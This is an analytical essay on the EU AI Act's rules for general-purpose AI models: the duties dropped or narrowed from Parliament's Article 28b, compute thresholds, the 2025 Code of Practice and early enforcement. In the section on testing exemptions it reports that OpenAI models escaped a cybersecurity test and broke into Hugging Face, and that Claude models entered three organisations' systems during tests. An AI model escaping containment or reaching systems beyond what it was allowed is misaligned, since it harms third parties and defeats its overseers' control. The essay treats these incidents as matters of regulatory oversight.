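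A developer can calculate a model's training compute before release, which makes the threshold easier to apply than "appropriate levels" of safety. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. The Act therefore lets a provider above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission place a model below the threshold in the upper tier. In doing so, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, results on capability tests and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, which it is currently reviewing.

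### The duties compared

This table compares Article 28b, as the European Parliament adopted it, with the final Act. "Narrowed" means the duty now applies only to models with systemic risk.

| Duty in Article 28b | Outcome | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks | Narrowed | Article 55: assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Use only datasets under appropriate data governance | Turned into documentation | Annex XI: describe the data, its origin and any checks for bias or unsuitable sources |
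| Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability and corrigibility | Dropped | No equivalent |
| Achieve appropriate safety and cybersecurity | Narrowed | Article 55: mitigate systemic risks and protect the model and its infrastructure |
| Evaluate and test the model extensively | Narrowed | Article 55: evaluation and adversarial testing. Other providers document their testing and its results |
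| Reduce energy use, once standards exist | Dropped | Article 40: the Commission requests standards on energy-efficient development |
| Make energy use measurable | Turned into documentation | Annex XI: known or estimated energy consumption |
| Give downstream providers documentation and instructions | Kept | Article 53 and Annex XII |
| Set up a quality management system | Dropped | Article 17 requires one only for high-risk systems |
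| Register the model in the EU database | Turned into documentation | Annex XI: much of the same information, available to authorities on request |
| Keep documentation for ten years | Kept for non-EU providers | Article 54: their representative in the EU keeps a copy |
| Generative AI: meet transparency obligations | Kept | Article 50: applies to providers of AI systems, who must also mark synthetic content |
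| Generative AI: safeguards against illegal output | Dropped | No direct equivalent |
| Generative AI: publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Kept | Article 53: the summary covers all training content |

The negotiations turned several duties to achieve a result into duties to describe what the developer had done. Under Article 28b, a developer that used a dataset without checking it for bias would have broken the law. Annex XI instead requires developers to describe their methods for detecting bias "where applicable", so a developer with no such methods could apparently leave that item out.

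The final Act does not use the word "corrigibility", but it still addresses the concern behind it for the upper tier. A recital in the draft of 6 December listed examples of systemic risks, and the final Act has a similar list, which includes problems of control over models that do not follow human intentions, models that copy themselves, and the spread of illegal content. Providers of very large models therefore have to consider some of the risks that Parliament wanted every provider to prevent. Article 55 does not mention the independent experts whom Parliament had suggested for evaluations.

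The final Act also has duties that Article 28b lacked. All providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. Under Article 52, they must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for the upper tier or after they learn that it will.

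Energy reporting changed again after the December session. The draft required every provider to include an energy entry in its technical documentation and placed a separate energy duty on the upper tier. Only the documentation requirement remains in the final Act.

Article 53 exempts open-source models from the duties to prepare technical documentation and to inform downstream providers. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and information on how to use it. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Parliament had given open developers almost no relief, so for a small research group this is the largest change in the text. The exemption disadvantages downstream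 companies, because the developer no longer has to explain the model's limitations to them.

### Who enforces the rules, and the fines

Parliament had wanted national authorities to enforce Article 28b, with an independent AI Office coordinating them. Article 88 of the final Act instead gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, through an AI Office that is part of the Commission and very different from the one Parliament proposed. This removed the need to decide which country should lead an investigation. But if the Commission does not act, national authorities cannot fine the developer under these rules, though they can ask the Commission to step in.

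The maximum fine rose from the higher of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover to the higher of €15 million or 3%. Under Article 101, the Commission must find that a provider acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses to hand over documents or give it access to a model for evaluation.

### Stanford's count of the requirements

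The Stanford researchers who had scored developers against Parliament's text published *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau et al.) on 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force. They counted 25 requirements and recorded whether each one called for disclosure or some other action, who would receive the information, and which providers had to comply.

Most of the 25 requirements are disclosures to authorities or downstream companies, often of the same information to both. Only one disclosure specific to general-purpose AI, the summary of training content, goes to the public. Apart from a copyright requirement, duties beyond disclosure apply only to models with systemic risk. The total is higher than the 22 requirements the researchers had counted in Parliament's version, but that alone does not make the final Act stricter.

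The researchers were not neutral about the outcome, having proposed their own compromise in December 2023. It also had two tiers, but based them mainly on a model's impact on the market. They regretted that the Act did not give outside researchers access to models or let users and others report harms, though Article 28b had not required either. The negotiators did reduce public information by dropping the duty to register models in the EU database.

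Bommasani and colleagues used estimates from the research group Epoch to list eight models from seven developers that would meet the 10^25 threshold, including Mistral Large. Mistral, the French company that had campaigned against the rules, probably had a model in the upper tier within a year of autumn 2023, when that tier had looked like a burden mainly for foreign companies.

### Two open models under both texts

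By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens operations. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 450 times as much.

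Article 28b would have given both developers the same obligations: all seven general duties, from risk reduction to registration, and the three for generative AI if their models powered chatbots.

Under the final Act, the developer of the smaller model probably has no obligations as a model provider. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and the smaller model falls just below that threshold. The threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. The draft of 6 December had suggested a billion parameters instead, which the smaller model easily exceeds. The guidelines also cover smaller versions that a developer makes from a larger general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations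 for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the same model had been trained on 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, it would exceed the compute threshold. Its developer would then need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, but the open-source exemption would remove the need for technical documentation.

The larger model is at almost four times the systemic-risk threshold, so its open release does not reduce Meta's duties. Unless Meta persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, it has to notify the Commission, provide full documentation, meet both copyright duties, evaluate the model and test it against attacks, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Because Meta released Llama 3.1 before August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's description of the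 transition period.

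## Enforcement since 2025 and the dispute over who won

The final Act required developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but did not specify how. The AI Office asked independent experts to set out the details in a Code of Practice. Nearly a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and officials took part in the drafting.

### The Code of Practice

The MEPs who had negotiated the law protested against the early drafts. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that Benifei and others wrote in March 2025 to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They complained that the drafts made it "entirely voluntary" to assess and mitigate various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and said the trilogue negotiators had never intended this. They asked Virkkunen to reject such a code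 if necessary. According to Agence Europe, Benifei had credited the December 2023 deal to "the resilience of the European Parliament", but he now feared that a voluntary code would undo part of it.

The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, gave the MEPs part of what they wanted. A company with a systemic-risk model must always analyse the risks of loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the result depends largely on what the company itself identifies. The company also decides how much risk is acceptable, though it must set measurable limits in advance.

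The Code normally requires signatories to have independent experts evaluate their systemic-risk models, while Article 55 of the Act does not mention outside evaluation. Signatories are exempt if they show that a model is about as safe as one that already complies, or that they could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code's two shorter chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers.

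Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first signatories, along with Mistral and Aleph Alpha, both of which had fought binding rules in 2023. Meta refused to sign. According to the European Commission, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join.

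### A year without penalties

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office discussed with developers how they assess and reduce risks, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" that would continue after August 2026.

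The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reports that groups representing authors, artists and publishers considered the rules ineffective from the start because developers did not have to name specific datasets or web domains in their training summaries. A year later, many developers had published only cursory summaries or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

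The EU also amended the Act before enforcement began, through a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Omnibus postponed certain high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The EU therefore began enforcing those rules, which the Commission had not proposed in 2021, before the high-risk rules around which it had designed the law.

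### The first information requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines and order a model off the market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers to report the developers whose models they use. A small firm that cannot get the documentation it needs can now complain to the Commission, which enforces the duty to provide it.

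The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

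Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal enquiries. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine if it does not answer.

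Some companies had already announced changes. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), OpenAI said it was publishing training-data summaries and adding signals that identify AI-generated content. Anthropic announced that future Claude models would add an invisible watermark to their text and that it would offer a tool to detect it. Anthropic said it was doing this to comply with the Act, which makes this one of the clearest cases of the law changing a product.

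### OpenAI, Anthropic and the exemption for testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own tests. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

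In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. Parliament's Article 28b did not require incident reporting. It is hard to tell whether the Act's reporting duty explains the companies' openness, since both had also signed the Code and were in regular contact with the AI Office.

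The companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to an October Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission was pressing both companies for more detail. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

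On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceeding or fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

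An investigation would face a legal obstacle, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) points out that this exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that applies when a model escapes a test meant to be contained. The companies could argue that they never chose to test in the real world. The Commission could answer that the model acted there anyway, and that letting it escape was a failure to assess risk.

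The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. Article 28b would not clearly have avoided the problem, since its duties also depended on a developer putting a model on the market or into service.

### The AI Office's staff and its critics

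Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, and Uuk put the whole Office at more than 125 in July 2026. The figures probably differ because of when and how people counted. By any of these counts, a few dozen specialists supervise the most advanced models from some of the world's richest companies. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the specialists.

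Critics disagree about how the Office should use these people. Voss, who had negotiated the Act for the EPP, hoped it would not "waste their energy on niche concerns" and would work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned against focusing only on cyberattacks and loss of control. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes both, along with the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, who feared that the US government would treat enforcement as an attack on American business.

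In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, the Future Society and two other AI policy groups, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, called on the Office to go further and use its full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for staff who could verify claims about computing power and test results.

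Critics have a stronger case on verification than on speed. The Office used its new powers within about three weeks and had escalated to formal requests about the summer's incidents by October. The year before that was slow because legislators had written the delay into the Act. Even a faster office would still depend on companies' own accounts if it could not check them.

### Did Parliament prevail?

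In its report on the December 2023 deal, Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed" over the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but that the Council had the upper hand on biometric identification and national security.

Agence Europe was right about whether developers would have binding duties, the question that nearly ended the negotiations. The events of 2026 suggest that binding duties mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code and voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office still needed more. Under the three governments' plan, the EU would have introduced sanctions only after systematic breaches of a code. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company that doesn't answer a second formal request, and Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed.

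The judgment fits the content of the rules less well, since most developers must now provide documentation, whereas Parliament had wanted them to reduce risks. Agence Europe published its article before the final text was settled, so it could report who had won the argument about binding rules but not how much of Article 28b would remain.

### How much credit belongs to advocates

Uuk, whose employer, FLI, had lobbied on the Act since 2021, argued in July 2026 that the law had adapted to general-purpose AI and that advocates had seen the gap early. The submissions of August 2021 support his claim about the advocates, and his claim about the law is also fair. He does not claim that FLI caused the change. He credits the Slovenian and French presidencies and says that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". He calls Parliament's regime "tiered", but Article 28b had no separate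 tier for the most powerful models. Negotiators agreed on that tier in the autumn.

The article's author note makes a larger claim, that Uuk "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. FLI certainly took part, which is enough to count as contributing, but it is harder to identify a part of the text that would have been different without FLI.

The Slovenian presidency added its article on general-purpose systems three months after the submissions of August 2021, so the submissions may have helped to put the subject on the agenda. But FLI was unhappy with the article, so its addition hardly shows that FLI got what it asked for.

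Parliament's change of course in 2023 is weak evidence of FLI's influence. FLI had been making its case for a year and a half when Tudorache said in February that the law would not cover generative AI in any depth. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January, according to Gstrein and colleagues, and the co-rapporteurs circulated their first draft in March. FLI called for a pause after that draft. The call prompted the twelve MEPs' letter of 17 April, the clearest documented response to anything FLI did, but members were already working on stricter rules for foundation models by then.

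Bertuzzi gives ChatGPT nearly all the credit for the decision to cover models. That explains Parliament's timing well but the Council's poorly, since the governments had spent a year on the subject before most people had heard of ChatGPT. It also doesn't explain why Parliament chose duties on developers over, say, a ban. Kai Zenner explains that choice better: he says Parliament wanted to deal with problems along the whole value chain. FLI and ALLAI had used much the same reasoning, so MEPs may have taken it from them or reached it themselves by looking at the same supply chain.

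The final definitions are closer to what FLI recommended. Gstrein and colleagues note that during the trilogues, Brakel and Uuk of FLI recommended including foundation models and generative AI in the category of general-purpose AI, and the final Act does have a single category. But the Council had used the term "general purpose" since 2021, and the Commission returned to it in its November 2023 compromise. Using the governments' own term was an obvious way to bring them closer to Parliament, regardless of what FLI recommended.

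The campaign of November 2023 is the strongest case for advocacy's influence. Binding rules were back in the negotiating text less than three weeks after France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation, and public objections from FLI and others may have made it easier for the three governments to retreat. But Parliament's negotiators had also made binding rules a condition of any agreement. That alone would probably have put pressure on governments that wanted a deal, though public support made it easier for Parliament to hold out.

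People worried about catastrophic risks did get much of what they had hoped for. The Act imposes extra duties for models above a computing threshold, including open-source ones. Here too, negotiators had been discussing such a tier since October. In 2022, FLI had also asked for outside checks before a general-purpose system went on sale and for registration in an EU database, but the Act requires neither for models.

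MEPs proposed the training-data summary when rights holders were already suing AI companies, so safety groups' arguments about control and misuse do not explain the law's copyright duties. In August 2026, the AI Office questioned more companies about these duties than about any other part of the law.

### A win for industry, a weak law or a burden?

Developers mainly wanted to keep binding duties off model makers, and they failed. Those who still see a win for industry can point to proposed duties that were dropped, such as registering models publicly and achieving an appropriate level of interpretability.

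Lobbying is a plausible explanation for some of these losses, but the duties on interpretability and corrigibility were so vague that a negotiator with no sympathy for the companies could also have wanted to remove them. Vagueness does not explain the loss of the public register, because developers have to prepare much of the same information for the authorities anyway.

In *The EU AI Act*, written soon after the Council approved the law in May 2024, the think tank Centre for Future Generations praised the EU for "holding firm" against lobbying but warned that the Act could become a "paper tiger". Its main objection was that developers of the most capable models would test their own models and report the results themselves, with no outside check before release. The Code later addressed part of this by asking for independent evaluators, though this applies only to signatories and has exceptions.

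The incidents of 2026 make the rest of the objection more convincing. The Centre wanted outside oversight during model development, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests. An evaluation shortly before release would have come too late. Requiring outsiders to check the test environment might have helped, although an inspector could have missed the weakness the models exploited.

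The law is strong enough to matter. Anthropic itself connects its watermark to the Act, and OpenAI does the same with its training summaries. The rights holders have the strongest evidence that the law is too weak, because many developers had still not produced a useful summary a year after the duty began. The August requests will test whether poor enforcement was the cause. If developers comply fully and authors still cannot tell whether a company used their work, the fault lies in the duty itself, as rights holders argued from the beginning.

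Industry complains that the Act is too heavy. Bertuzzi reports the argument that companies must spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on engineers, and expects that some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks late. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz are among the firms that have warned about Europe's competitiveness, according to The Decision Magazine. But a carmaker or aircraft manufacturer that builds on another company's model has more to fear from the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus has postponed, than from the model rules, which entitle it to documentation from the developer.

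A better argument is that the rules burden Europe's own model developers. A small company has fewer people than Google to write a copyright policy and technical documentation, and open-source developers are exempt from only part of this work. Small European developers such as Pleias and LINAGORA signed the Code, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which gives some reason to doubt that the work is prohibitive, though they may have preferred the Code to proving compliance some other way. To show that the rules are holding these companies back, critics would need figures for what compliance costs them, separate from the rest of the Act.
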